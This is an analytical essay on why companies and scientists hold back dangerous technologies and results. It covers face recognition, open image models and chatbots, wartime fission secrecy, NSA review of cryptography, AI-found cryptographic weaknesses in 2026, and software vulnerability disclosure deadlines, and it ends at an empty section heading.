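Google built a system that could identify strangers from photographs long before a start-up sold one. In 2011 its executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, said that Google had decided not to release the system and that, as far as he knew, it was the only technology the company had built and then stopped. Facebook engineers later made an internal app that named colleagues when someone pointed a phone at them. Facebook did not release it either, although it used face recognition to suggest whom users should tag in photographs.

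Clearview AI collected more than three billion pictures from Facebook, YouTube and other websites without asking the people in them. It sold an app that compared a photograph of a stranger with this collection and returned matching pictures, with links to where they had appeared. In January 2020 the *New York Times* revealed that police were using the app widely. The company said more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using it in the previous year.

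The incumbents did not launch competing products. Google, Facebook and other companies sent Clearview letters demanding that it stop taking pictures from their sites. Facebook became more restrained in November 2021, about 21 months after the *Times* article, when it shut down its tagging system and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people.

At the start of 2026, neither Google nor Meta let the public identify strangers by searching for their faces. Google Photos could group pictures of the same person within a user's own collection, and Meta used face recognition to fight scams that used celebrities' pictures. But in February 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Meta planned to add a feature known internally as "Name Tag" to its smart glasses, possibly that year. It would let wearers identify some of the people in front of them. Meta was considering limits, such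 as recognizing only people whom the wearer knew through a Meta service or people with public accounts, which would make the feature narrower than Clearview's search.

An internal document from 2025 proposed launching when groups likely to object would be busy with other political concerns. If the report is accurate, people at Meta still expected disapproval and thought it could hurt the company. The plan also suggests that the restraint might end because of a new Meta product, more than six years after Clearview became widely known.

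### Why one defection did not spread

Face search differed from the other technologies in several ways that affect what an incumbent gains by waiting.

| Technology | Legal liability in advance | Main demand | Could the public try it? | Incumbents' customers at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image generators | Unclear | Artists, businesses, the public | Yes | OpenAI's, few of Google's |
| Chatbots | Unclear | Businesses, the public | Yes | Google's search users |
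| Open weights | Mostly unclear | Developers, businesses | Yes | OpenAI's paying users |
| Clearview's face search | High in some places | Police | No | Few |

Liability was unusually easy to predict. A 2008 Illinois law lets people sue companies for collecting their face data without consent. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case over its tagging feature, and in 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion under a similar state law.

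The same kind of law threatened Clearview much less, because a company cannot pay more than it has. To settle claims from Illinois and elsewhere, Clearview agreed to give the people suing it 23 percent of the company, a stake then valued at about $50 million. European authorities fined it tens of millions of euros, but Clearview had no office there and argued that their laws did not apply to it. A new company can sometimes bear liability that would ruin an established one, which helps explain why only Clearview went ahead with a release.

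Demand and visibility also mattered. Police forces bought Clearview's app, but ordinary people could not try it. Under a 2022 settlement with civil-liberties groups, the company agreed not to sell its database to most private businesses in the United States. The app was unlikely to draw users away from Google Search or Facebook. ChatGPT, by contrast, had an estimated 100 million monthly users after two months, and they could ask it questions they would otherwise have put to Google.

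There was probably some public demand for face search too, since a website called PimEyes sells it to anyone. But PimEyes has remained a small business, and an advertising company such as Google would have risked far more in lawsuits and public anger than it could hope to gain by copying it.

With so few cases, it is hard to separate these causes. Face search had high liability, little public visibility and few customers for incumbents to lose, and any of these might have been enough to keep incumbents from releasing. The image generators allow a slightly better comparison, because OpenAI and Google faced the same new competitor under the same laws. OpenAI, which was selling images, opened its service 37 days after the competitor's release, while Google, which wasn't selling them, offered only limited demonstrations. When ChatGPT threatened its search business a few months later, Google moved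 much faster. Google's worries about its reputation were similar in both cases, so the risk of losing customers probably explains most of the difference.

Liability can change this calculation only if the company expects to pay. Within five months of releasing its image generator, Stability AI faced a class-action lawsuit over its use of artists' work (Smith, 2023, *OpenAI's actions 'fundamentally wrong', says Stability AI's Emad Mostaque*). But nobody knew whether the training was legal, and competitors kept releasing image generators while the courts considered the question.

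### Was there a norm to break?

These episodes may not involve norms. Google may have been cautious because releasing would have hurt it more than it helped, and then changed its mind when ChatGPT made the opposite true. If so, Google was never following a rule that depended on what others did or approved of.

To tell whether incumbents were following a norm or looking only at their profits, it helps to ask what their restraint depended on before a competitor released, and whether anyone punished the company that released first. The timing of the incumbents' own releases cannot settle the question, because both kinds of company would release after a competitor had.

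Google explained its decision to hold back LaMDA by citing its brand, its size, the model's quality and the memory of Microsoft's chatbot Tay. It did not mention an understanding with other labs. When its executives compared Google with start-ups, they said Google had more to lose, not that the start-ups had broken a rule. These explanations fit well with the simpler reading that Google held back for its own reasons rather than to follow a shared norm.

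Anthropic's case is harder to classify. The company held back a product it could have sold, and it tied the decision to what others had made public. But this could be a private policy of not releasing anything far ahead of its competitors, which would depend on what they release and not on whether they would disapprove. In its published explanation, Anthropic does not claim that other labs expected it to wait.

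The defectors also faced few consequences. Stability AI received plenty of criticism, including from a member of the US Congress who urged the White House to act, but it raised $101 million in October 2022, less than two months after the release. By January 2023, OpenAI was negotiating a $10 billion investment from Microsoft. No large lab is known to have refused to work with either company because of these releases. Clearview faced much heavier penalties, but mainly from courts and regulators. The letters from Google and Facebook were about Clearview copying their users' pictures, so they are not evidence that the companies were defending a shared rule against face search.

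In 2022, there was probably no industry-wide norm against releasing image generators or chatbots. Each large company was cautious for its own reasons. That was a weaker arrangement than the one in 2019, when objections from OpenAI and others led Zellers and AI21 to hold back models they thought were safe.

Google's risk of embarrassment depended partly on whether another company had already gotten the public used to chatbots that made things up. Each release lowers that risk for the next company, so this kind of caution can collapse across an industry as a norm would, even if no company has promised to hold back.

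### The defectors' reasons

Mostaque objected to leaving decisions about AI to "self-appointed people in Palo Alto", the columnist Parmy Olson reported in the Taipei Times (2022). OpenAI was then blocking users in Ukraine, China, Russia and several other countries, and Mostaque told Smith that blocking Ukrainians was "fundamentally wrong". OpenAI replied that conditions in some countries made access difficult or impossible, and that it was trying to add more countries. If OpenAI had been the only supplier, all of Ukraine would have gone without the technology. The exchange shows a weakness of hosted access, because the owner can exclude people for reasons unrelated to the model's danger.

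Stability AI also argued, in an interview with Innovation Origins, that if a company had built such a model behind closed doors, outsiders would have lacked the expertise even to discuss it. Later events partly support this argument for outside scrutiny. Stability AI had disclosed that it used LAION-5B, a public collection of web images. In 2023 researchers at Stanford searched the collection and confirmed that it contained links to more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse, and its owners took it offline. Outsiders could not have checked OpenAI's private training data in this way. But the discovery was possible because the data was open, and Stability AI could have disclosed the data without publishing the weights.

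Mostaque also argued that fake images were coming anyway and that people would learn to distrust them. He said developers in Russia had already replicated his model. Olson agreed that another company would have released something similar. Casper and colleagues accepted that abusive image generators were probably inevitable, but not that they had to arrive so soon. They thought a delay would have given regulators and safety researchers more time. They also blamed OpenAI, because its paper had shown competitors what was possible and described much of the method. Stability AI had confirmed that DALL-E 2 was a main source of inspiration.

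DeepSeek and Stability AI both had business reasons for openness, though this does not make their ideals insincere. In 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, argued that secrecy gave a company only a temporary lead, while publishing earned respect and attracted good staff. Stability AI planned to give its basic model away and charge businesses for a hosted version and for custom models.

Olson shared Mostaque's distrust of a few powerful companies but doubted that publication by itself was democratic, since democracy also needs oversight. Stability AI had asked several thousand supporters on the chat service Discord when to release. This involved more people than an executive meeting but gave no say to people who might appear in fake pictures. Companies can also use the language of access for very different products. Olson noted that Clearview, which sold its tool to the police, spoke of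 wanting to "democratize facial recognition".

### Harms and benefits

Open image generators quickly became useful. Developers built Stable Diffusion into drawing programs, according to *Text-to-Image Generation and the Path to Truly Open AI*, and Hawkins and colleagues list architecture, animation, education and advertising among the fields that use such models. One reader argued in a reply to Casper and colleagues that free software matters most to amateurs who cannot pay for a service or who need a tool in another language. LLaMA also helped researchers. In March 2023 a group at Stanford spent less than $600 adapting the smallest version to follow instructions, which let universities study a kind of model they could not have afforded to train.

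Abuse also followed quickly, and Reddit banned several forums devoted to AI-generated pornography within weeks of Stable Diffusion's release. Hawkins and colleagues later found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants made to depict particular people, from celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of 2,000 variants the researchers examined closely, 96 percent depicted women, and many descriptions indicated that the maker wanted sexual images. Making a variant took as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

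Some of these variants used Flux, a newer open model from a different company, so Stability AI is not responsible for all of them. People also made fake pornography before 2022, but open models reduced the skill and time it took.

The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) counted 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. The foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material, found 3,443 AI-generated videos that year, up from 13 in 2024. It does not say how many were made with Stable Diffusion, but it calls open-source systems the "tool of choice" for offenders, who can run them offline without moderation. Some offender forums ban members who try to use hosted services, because the operator might identify them.

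This is unusually direct evidence that hosted access deters some abusers, but hosting helps only if the operator wants to prevent abuse. Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, the hosted chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, generated large numbers of sexualized pictures of real women from ordinary photographs. xAI restricted the feature after public protests and investigations in several countries.

The effect of releasing first is harder to judge for ChatGPT. Hundreds of millions of people came to use it every week, which suggests they found it valuable. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide and helped him plan it. But Google, Anthropic and others would probably have released chatbots eventually, so releasing first can account only for benefits and harms that came sooner as a result, and for harms that more testing would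 have prevented.

Clearview's app has helped police identify suspects and child victims, but it has also contributed to mistakes. In November 2022, police in Georgia arrested Randal Quran Reid for thefts in Louisiana after Louisiana officers relied on a Clearview match. Reid, who said he had never visited Louisiana, spent nearly a week in jail.

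## Scientists who keep results out of print

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can still sell access to it, but a scientist who withholds a result usually gets nothing in return and may lose the credit to whoever publishes it first. Physicists faced this problem in 1939, when some of them realized that uranium might make a new kind of bomb possible. Their first attempt to withhold results failed within weeks, but a second succeeded in 1940.

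### Szilard's request

In December 1938, scientists discovered that neutrons can split uranium nuclei, a process called fission. If each fission releases two neutrons and both split other nuclei, one fission starts a chain reaction, causing two more fissions, then four, and more than a thousand at the tenth step.

Leo Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian physicist living in New York, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), pieced together what he did next from the participants' papers and later interviews. On February 2, 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a research group in Paris. He warned that chain reactions might lead to extremely dangerous bombs and that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject. He asked for nothing definite but said he would send a cable if his colleagues agreed on any steps.

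Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot about his own fission research and did not mention secrecy. When Szilard first suggested secrecy to him, Fermi had answered "Nuts!" Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the Paris group reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues had independently found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on March 16, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publishing was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to delay publication.

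The French article then convinced Fermi that no secret was left. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction can keep going. He also thought restraint would give the Americans leverage, because they could read Joliot's results but he could not read theirs.

On March 31 Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts. A group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. The plan mainly lacked the consent of the French.

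### Why the Paris group published

Joliot's group answered around April 5 that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". They had learned that an American news service had already reported the Washington group's work. Szilard explained that this work concerned a different, harmless kind of neutron emission, and asked again. Joliot cabled back: "Question studied my opinion is to publish now."

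The French later recalled several reasons. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle. The group feared that others would get the credit, and that without it they would struggle to raise money for nuclear power, which they expected sooner than a bomb. They found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to a pact that was unprecedented and, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringe of Columbia's physics department. Even if everyone did, they doubted that the manuscripts would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union.

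Much of this was a judgment about what rivals would do. In the earlier model, holding back makes sense only if *q*, the probability that rivals also hold back, is high enough. The French thought *q* was low, although Columbia had already delayed its papers. Weart suggests that the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

On April 7 the group sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the article convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. A British physicist decided to warn his government, and German scientists wrote to their education ministry and War Office. At Columbia, the senior physicist George Pegram concluded that secrecy was hopeless, and the Americans published too.

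### Breit's committee

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but those in the United States, which was still neutral, continued. In April 1940, the only response Szilard could get from the US government's uranium committee was an admiral's suggestion that physicists censor themselves.

Szilard had already asked the *Physical Review* to hold back his own calculations for a nuclear reactor. He also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to withhold a doctoral thesis that was in proof. Szilard thought young physicists should be compensated for such sacrifices, and suggested a fund to supplement their salaries.

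Anderson and Fermi had also found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a suitable moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but this time Pegram asked him to keep it secret. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption incorrectly, gave up on it, and turned to deuterium, of which they never had enough. Weart thinks that publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The secrecy also hurt the Allies, because the British followed French scientists who had fled to England and were committed to deuterium, and so they too regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

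Szilard's persuasion worked only on people he could reach. In late May he got Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that reactors could produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. But on June 15 the *Physical Review* published a letter by two Berkeley physicists reporting the first step of that process. They had not seen the connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

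Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had by then found a more systematic method. As chair of a National Research Council subcommittee on uranium, he wrote to journal editors proposing that his committee see fission papers before publication. The committee passed the papers around by mail, released the harmless ones, and withheld the rest, showing them only to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks, without any government official taking part, his committee controlled the publication of all American fission research.

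Better organization was only part of the reason. France was falling to the German army, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. The editors and authors might have refused Breit, too, if he had asked in peacetime.

### What a journal can check

In 1939 each laboratory had to trust all the others. A year later only a few editors had to cooperate, because nearly all important American physics papers went through John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*. An editor can also stop a paper whose author has never heard of the agreement or doesn't realize that the result is dangerous.

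The recorded dates removed much of the reason to defect. In the earlier example, releasing alone was worth 5 and joint restraint 3. If a guarantee of later credit is worth at least 2 to an author who waits, publishing first has no advantage. But the author must trust the committee to keep its promise, and a foreign rival outside the arrangement can still publish first.

Withholding every paper on a subject can also reveal that there is a secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from Western journals. He inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build one. A committee could make such a gap less obvious by releasing harmless papers, but only if there were enough of them.

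Preprint servers, which put papers online without peer review, have made it harder for editors to keep results from spreading, because anyone may already have read a paper by the time a journal or conference receives it. A server's moderators could refuse a dangerous paper, but the author could post it on a personal website the same day. Companies sometimes skip journals altogether, as Anthropic did in November 2026 when it released a collection of mathematical results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. An AI company's internal review is now often the only chance to stop its researchers' work from being published, and the company has a commercial interest in the decision.

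### The NSA and voluntary review

Cryptographers tried a weaker version of Breit's system in peacetime. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) traces the dispute over cryptography research to 1977, when the engineering society IEEE planned a symposium with papers on powerful new encryption methods. An employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, warned the society that it and the speakers might face prosecution under arms export law. The symposium went ahead, and the NSA's director later denied that the agency had tried to suppress research, citing a Senate committee's finding that the employee had acted on his own.

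In 1978 the US Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, to keep an encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It withdrew the order after protests. In 1980 the NSA objected to research proposals by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, saying that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security.

The American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they had not sought security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. They proposed a trial in which authors would voluntarily send manuscripts to the NSA at the same time as to a journal. The agency would explain, as far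 as it could, any changes or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of two people chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals would have to comply with the result.

Davida, a member, wrote the only dissent. He argued that basic research was hard to separate from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and that a voluntary scheme could be a first step towards a compulsory one.

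By 1982 the scheme had handled about 46 papers, in a field that published fewer than 100 a year. The NSA saw a security problem in only two, and all parties settled both cases to their satisfaction. This may mean that dangerous papers were rare, or that authors who expected objections chose not to submit.

The scheme faded over the following years, probably because it lost its advantages as the field grew. It had relied on a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another. The NSA already worried that private companies were drawing more people into cryptography, and that a "blockbuster" paper might get into print when the agency and the journal reviewed it at the same time. A cryptography journal could also print a paper over the NSA's objection, while Breit's editors had waited for his committee to decide.

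Researchers and the government also disagreed about what was dangerous. Wallerstein pointed out that businesses needed strong encryption to protect themselves from fraud and sabotage, so too much secrecy could damage national security. In 1996 the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* still listed NSA review of material for open meetings as one cause of conflict with academics.

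### The findings of December 2026

The argument resumed when AI companies began to find weaknesses in cryptography. At first Anthropic published what it found. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected a system in use.

The results on GitHub concerned lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic showed them to several cryptographers two weeks before the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared. The group found that the new attack would take vastly more computation against the current standards than older attacks that were already far from practical.

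The findings that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in December are different because they concern cryptography that already protects the internet. The companies wrote in a joint statement that the weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards. They had closely consulted the US government about what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. Both planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

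Rumors of secret findings had spread before the statement. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes vague social media posts by employees, and researchers who claimed to have seen the findings. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, attributes much of the early talk to a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had written that labs were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells". Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported that the review group formed amid such rumors.

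A partial disclosure, like the missing fission papers, can help an attacker. The government and the companies recommended standards based on different mathematics and said that the weaknesses do not affect those standards, which also indicated which systems were worth attacking.

### How long silence can last

Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, so others can probably do the same. The joint statement doesn't reveal whether they found the same ones. If they did, a third group could find them too, and if they didn't, weaknesses of this kind may be common enough for an attacker to find another.

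A simple model shows how quickly the protection could run out. Suppose *k* other groups are searching independently, and each would need *m* months on average, with the same chance of success in any month. The probability that none of them has succeeded after *t* months is

**e^(−kt/m).**

The companies need about seven months, to the end of June 2027, to finish moving their own systems. If five other groups would each need a year on average, the chance that none succeeds in that time is about 5 percent. If each would need three years on average, it is about 38 percent. These inputs are invented, and real groups are not independent, since they read the same papers and may use similar models. But the average time needed should fall as models improve, and it may fall further once people know there is something to find.

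A group that rediscovers a weakness may also keep quiet and exploit it, so public silence could last for years after the secret had stopped protecting anyone. The companies seem to recognize this, since they warned that "American labs are not the only research labs" and urged everyone to migrate.

The joint statement cites *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, in which the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) also concludes that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Yet Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request, according to a Reuters report summarized in Faisal (2026), *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October.

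*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026) reported that the NSA was also considering formal rules. The rules could require security clearances for sensitive research, limit how commercial users may use AI models to find weaknesses, and give the agency a first look at significant findings. These rules would be close to the compulsory system that the study group rejected, and to what Davida feared a voluntary scheme would lead to. A critic quoted in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) objected that there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

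Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, criticizes how officials handled the disclosure. They did not name the affected algorithms, and the experts who could have explained the danger stayed quiet. Soghoian argues that the resulting panic is a wasteful way to carry out a major upgrade, and that cryptographers should be briefed and free to talk. Naming an algorithm would help its users decide what to replace first, but would also narrow an attacker's search. Whether naming is the better choice depends on how hard the attacks are to rediscover from a name alone, which outsiders cannot judge without seeing the attacks.

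### Safety or commercial secrecy?

AI companies also withhold research to protect their business. In 2019 Google published a list of the factors it considered when reviewing research for possible abuse. The list, quoted by Whittlestone and Ovadya, included the scale of the benefits and risks, how unusual the work was, and whether anything could reduce the harm, but not competition. In April 2025, however, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic, and that researchers found it harder to publish work that might help competitors or make Google's models look bad.

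The results a company withholds can help outsiders judge its motives. Anthropic published attacks that affected no system in use and withheld attacks on deployed cryptography. That pattern fits a safety policy better than a commercial one, because a company protecting a technical lead would also hide harmless methods that rivals could use. This evidence is limited because the published attacks also advertised Claude's abilities, and the withheld methods might reveal something valuable about unreleased models.

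Companies can also let others check their claims. In the blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that a complete attack is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers secret keys. A company that wants to hide its method could instead solve test keys supplied by outsiders and return only the solutions. Attacks that only reduce the computation needed are harder to check. A computer can verify a proof, but experts still have to check that the theorem means what the company claims.

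The Cryptography Incident Review Group asks labs to report what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. Labs could publish much of this without revealing an attack, and a lab that refused to share even its failures would be harder to believe. For AI research in general, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute proposed panels of outside experts and a record of papers rejected because of their risks, listing the authors' institutions. If a company's rejected papers mostly covered its most profitable products, readers would have reason to suspect its motives.

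A safety reason for withholding results should also weaken once the danger has passed. Breit planned to publish the withheld fission papers eventually, but the December statement sets no date or condition for publishing the attacks. Safety will be a much less convincing explanation if the companies still withhold them after users have replaced the affected systems and old encrypted data no longer needs protection.

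## How software security settled on private reports and deadlines

People who report software flaws privately usually set a date for publishing the details, and the vendor, the company or project that maintains the software, has until then to fix the flaw. Anthropic and OpenAI set no such date in December 2026. The practice of setting deadlines grew out of a long fight over who should control when the details are published.

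### Silence without a time limit

In the 1990s vendors often ignored private reports. Koch (2000), in *Hacking For The Common Good?*, wrote that vendors' response, if any, was "less than gracious", and that they often accused hackers of promoting the flaws. A vendor that did reply could take as long as it liked to fix the flaw. According to Errata Security's *A Call for Better Vulnerability Response* (2015), Microsoft sometimes left flaws unfixed for years, and researchers kept quiet because much of the security industry depended on Microsoft for business. Robert Graham, who wrote the post, had clashed with Microsoft himself, but Google complained of similar delays in *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010).

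Some researchers turned to **full disclosure**, publishing everything about a flaw to everyone at once. They argued that attackers might already be using the flaw, that users could protect themselves only if they knew about it, and that publicity made vendors hurry. Vendors called this reckless because it also informed attackers who had not known about the flaw. Many researchers published on the mailing list BugTraq. Huger (2000), whose company ran the list, wrote in July 2000 that full disclosure was "becoming a norm".

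### From five days to ninety

In June 2000, a hacker known as Rain Forest Puppy wrote one of the first compromises, *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (Rain Forest Puppy, 2000). Vendors had been complaining that researchers gave them no chance to respond, and some cited an "unwritten" standard of advance notice. His written standard gave a vendor two working days to acknowledge a report and allowed the researcher to publish after another five. He promised to follow it himself and invited others to use or change it.

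Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Koch the policy was "pretty good" but had doubts about its short time limits. She also thought asking for credit and compensation could look like extortion, and she worried about researchers publishing working attack code. Rain Forest Puppy answered that vendors only had to show they were working on a fix, and that by compensation he meant things like a full copy of the product. He defended publishing attack code, saying that many customers refused to fix a flaw until someone proved it was exploitable, and that attackers could write the code themselves in 24 hours.

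That October the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which tracks security threats and issues public warnings, adopted a deadline too. Hernan (2000), in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, announced that CERT would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix existed, with exceptions for cases such as flaws attackers were already using. CERT had not published unfixed flaws before, according to Luening (2000), in *Security group issues ultimatum for bug patches*, and it still refused to publish attack code. ZDNet UK's *CERT to disclose software flaws* (2000) suggested that the change might end a fight that had lasted more than a decade.

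Eight days after CERT's rule took effect, Rain Forest Puppy published the second version of his policy, *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (2000), drawing on more than 400 suggestions. He gave vendors five working days to reply and asked them for an update at least every five working days after that. A vendor that stayed in touch could expect as much time as it reasonably needed.

By late November, a BugTraq reader was citing this policy against Georgi Guninski, a researcher who had given Microsoft only four days. *Re* (Rain Forest Puppy, 2000), a reply on the same list, defended Guninski and insisted the policy was only one suggestion. Within six weeks, people were using one man's promise about his own conduct to judge another researcher, which is better evidence of a norm than anything in the chatbot releases of 2022 and 2023.

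The argument over timing continued in 2010, when Tavis Ormandy, a Google engineer, published a Microsoft flaw five days after reporting it. Critics called him irresponsible. He replied in a tweet, quoted in iTnews' *Google*, that he had spent those five days trying to negotiate a fix within 60 days. Google then proposed 60 days as the upper limit for fixing critical flaws in widely used software. It also objected to calling private reporting "responsible disclosure", because the term made anyone who published look irresponsible, even if the vendor had stalled for years. The same month, Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) introduced the more neutral term in its title.

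In July 2014 Google announced Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. The team reported each flaw privately to the vendor and gave it 90 days to release a fix before making the details public.

| Date | Policy | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| June 2000 | RFPolicy, version 1 | 2 working days to reply, then 5 more |
| October 9, 2000 | CERT | 45 days |
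| October 17, 2000 | RFPolicy, version 2 | 5 working days to reply, longer with regular contact |
| July 2010 | Google's proposal | 60 days for critical flaws |
| July 2014 | Project Zero | 90 days |
| February 2015 | Project Zero | 90 days, plus up to 14 if a fix is on its way |
| January 2020 | Project Zero | Details on day 90 even if the fix comes sooner |
| 2021 | Project Zero | 90 days to fix, then 30 for users to install the fix |

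Researchers and companies agreed on a private report followed by a deadline, but never on how long the deadline should be. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still gives 45 days, while the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws and reports them to vendors, chose 120 days. An internet draft in 2002 and later ISO standards formalized parts of the practice.

### What each side holds

A deadline works because the finder and the vendor each have something the other wants. The finder can stay silent while the vendor prepares a fix. The vendor can supply the fix, public credit and sometimes money. The finder can also hurt the vendor by publishing, and the vendor can hurt the finder by refusing credit or involving its lawyers.

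Suppose that fixing a flaw on time costs a vendor *C* more than fixing it at leisure, and that publication without a fix would cost it *L* in emergency work and lost customers. If the vendor thinks the finder will carry out the threat with probability *θ*, it fixes the flaw on time when

**θL > C.**

If *L* is 100 and *C* is 60, the vendor hurries only if *θ* is above 0.6, so it can ignore a finder who gives way half the time. If a finder always publishes when a deadline is missed, the vendor will work to meet the deadline, and the finder will seldom have to publish.

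Publishing an unfixed flaw is unpleasant for the finder too, since it may harm users and the public may blame the finder. A researcher with only one flaw to report has little to gain from publishing it when the deadline passes. Project Zero has reported more than 2,000, so each time it publishes an unfixed flaw on deadline, vendors have more reason to believe the next deadline.

AI companies that hold back a model have no such threat against a rival, because releasing their own model in response would add to the danger. They are also waiting for something much vaguer than a patch. In 2019, Connor Leahy gave people 25 days to talk him out of publishing his copy of GPT-2. This resembled a disclosure deadline, except that OpenAI could only try to persuade him, since it could not have fixed the problem of machine-written propaganda in that time.

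### Do deadlines speed up fixes?

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) explain in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* that, in theory, whoever sets the deadline can influence both how fast a vendor works and how good its patch is. Using data on real flaws, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) estimated in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that disclosure made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to arrive on any given day. If that daily chance stayed constant, a flaw that would take 100 days to fix in secret would take a little over 40 once it was public.

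It is hard to establish whether public disclosure makes vendors fix flaws faster. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyzed data that Arora and colleagues had made available, covering 2,242 cases from 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, vendors took longer to fix public flaws than private ones. A likely reason is that researchers reported the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors dealt with those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, the blog's analysis found that privately reported flaws took 35 percent longer to fix than public ones, or 63 percent longer in a revised model.

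However, its published results seem to show the opposite. The method, a Cox regression, estimates the rate at which patches arrive, so the positive coefficient for private reports means faster patches, unless the variable is mislabeled. Given that uncertainty and the model's poor fit to the data, the reanalysis is not useful evidence for either side.

Project Zero's figures are more recent, but they come from the team that sets the deadline. Google (2015) reported that vendors had fixed 85 percent of 154 flaws within 90 days, and 95 percent of the 73 reported and fixed since October 2014. Much of that improvement could be an illusion, because only about 135 days had passed since the start of October, and the slowest cases were still unfixed and so were left out of the count.

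Project Zero (2019) keeps a longer record, last updated in July 2025. It covers 1,927 flaws since the 14-day grace period began in February 2015.

| Outcome | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed within 90 days | 1,629 | 84.5% |
| Fixed in the grace period | 238 | 12.4% |
| Published without a fix | 60 | 3.1% |

Project Zero adds the first two rows to report that vendors fix 96.9 percent of flaws on time. The share fixed within 90 days is almost the same as in early 2015, so the two-week grace period accounts for most of the difference. About one in eight fixes arrived during the grace period, which suggests that vendors were timing their work to the final deadline.

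There is no comparison group, but Google's researchers recall that for over a decade before they set deadlines, they let vendors choose the timing, and many fixes took more than six months while others never came. Project Zero says one vendor later became 40 percent faster at fixing flaws over seven years. It also says some vendors moved its reports ahead of others that had no deadline, so some of the gain may have come from delaying fixes for flaws that other people reported.

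### The quarrel with Microsoft

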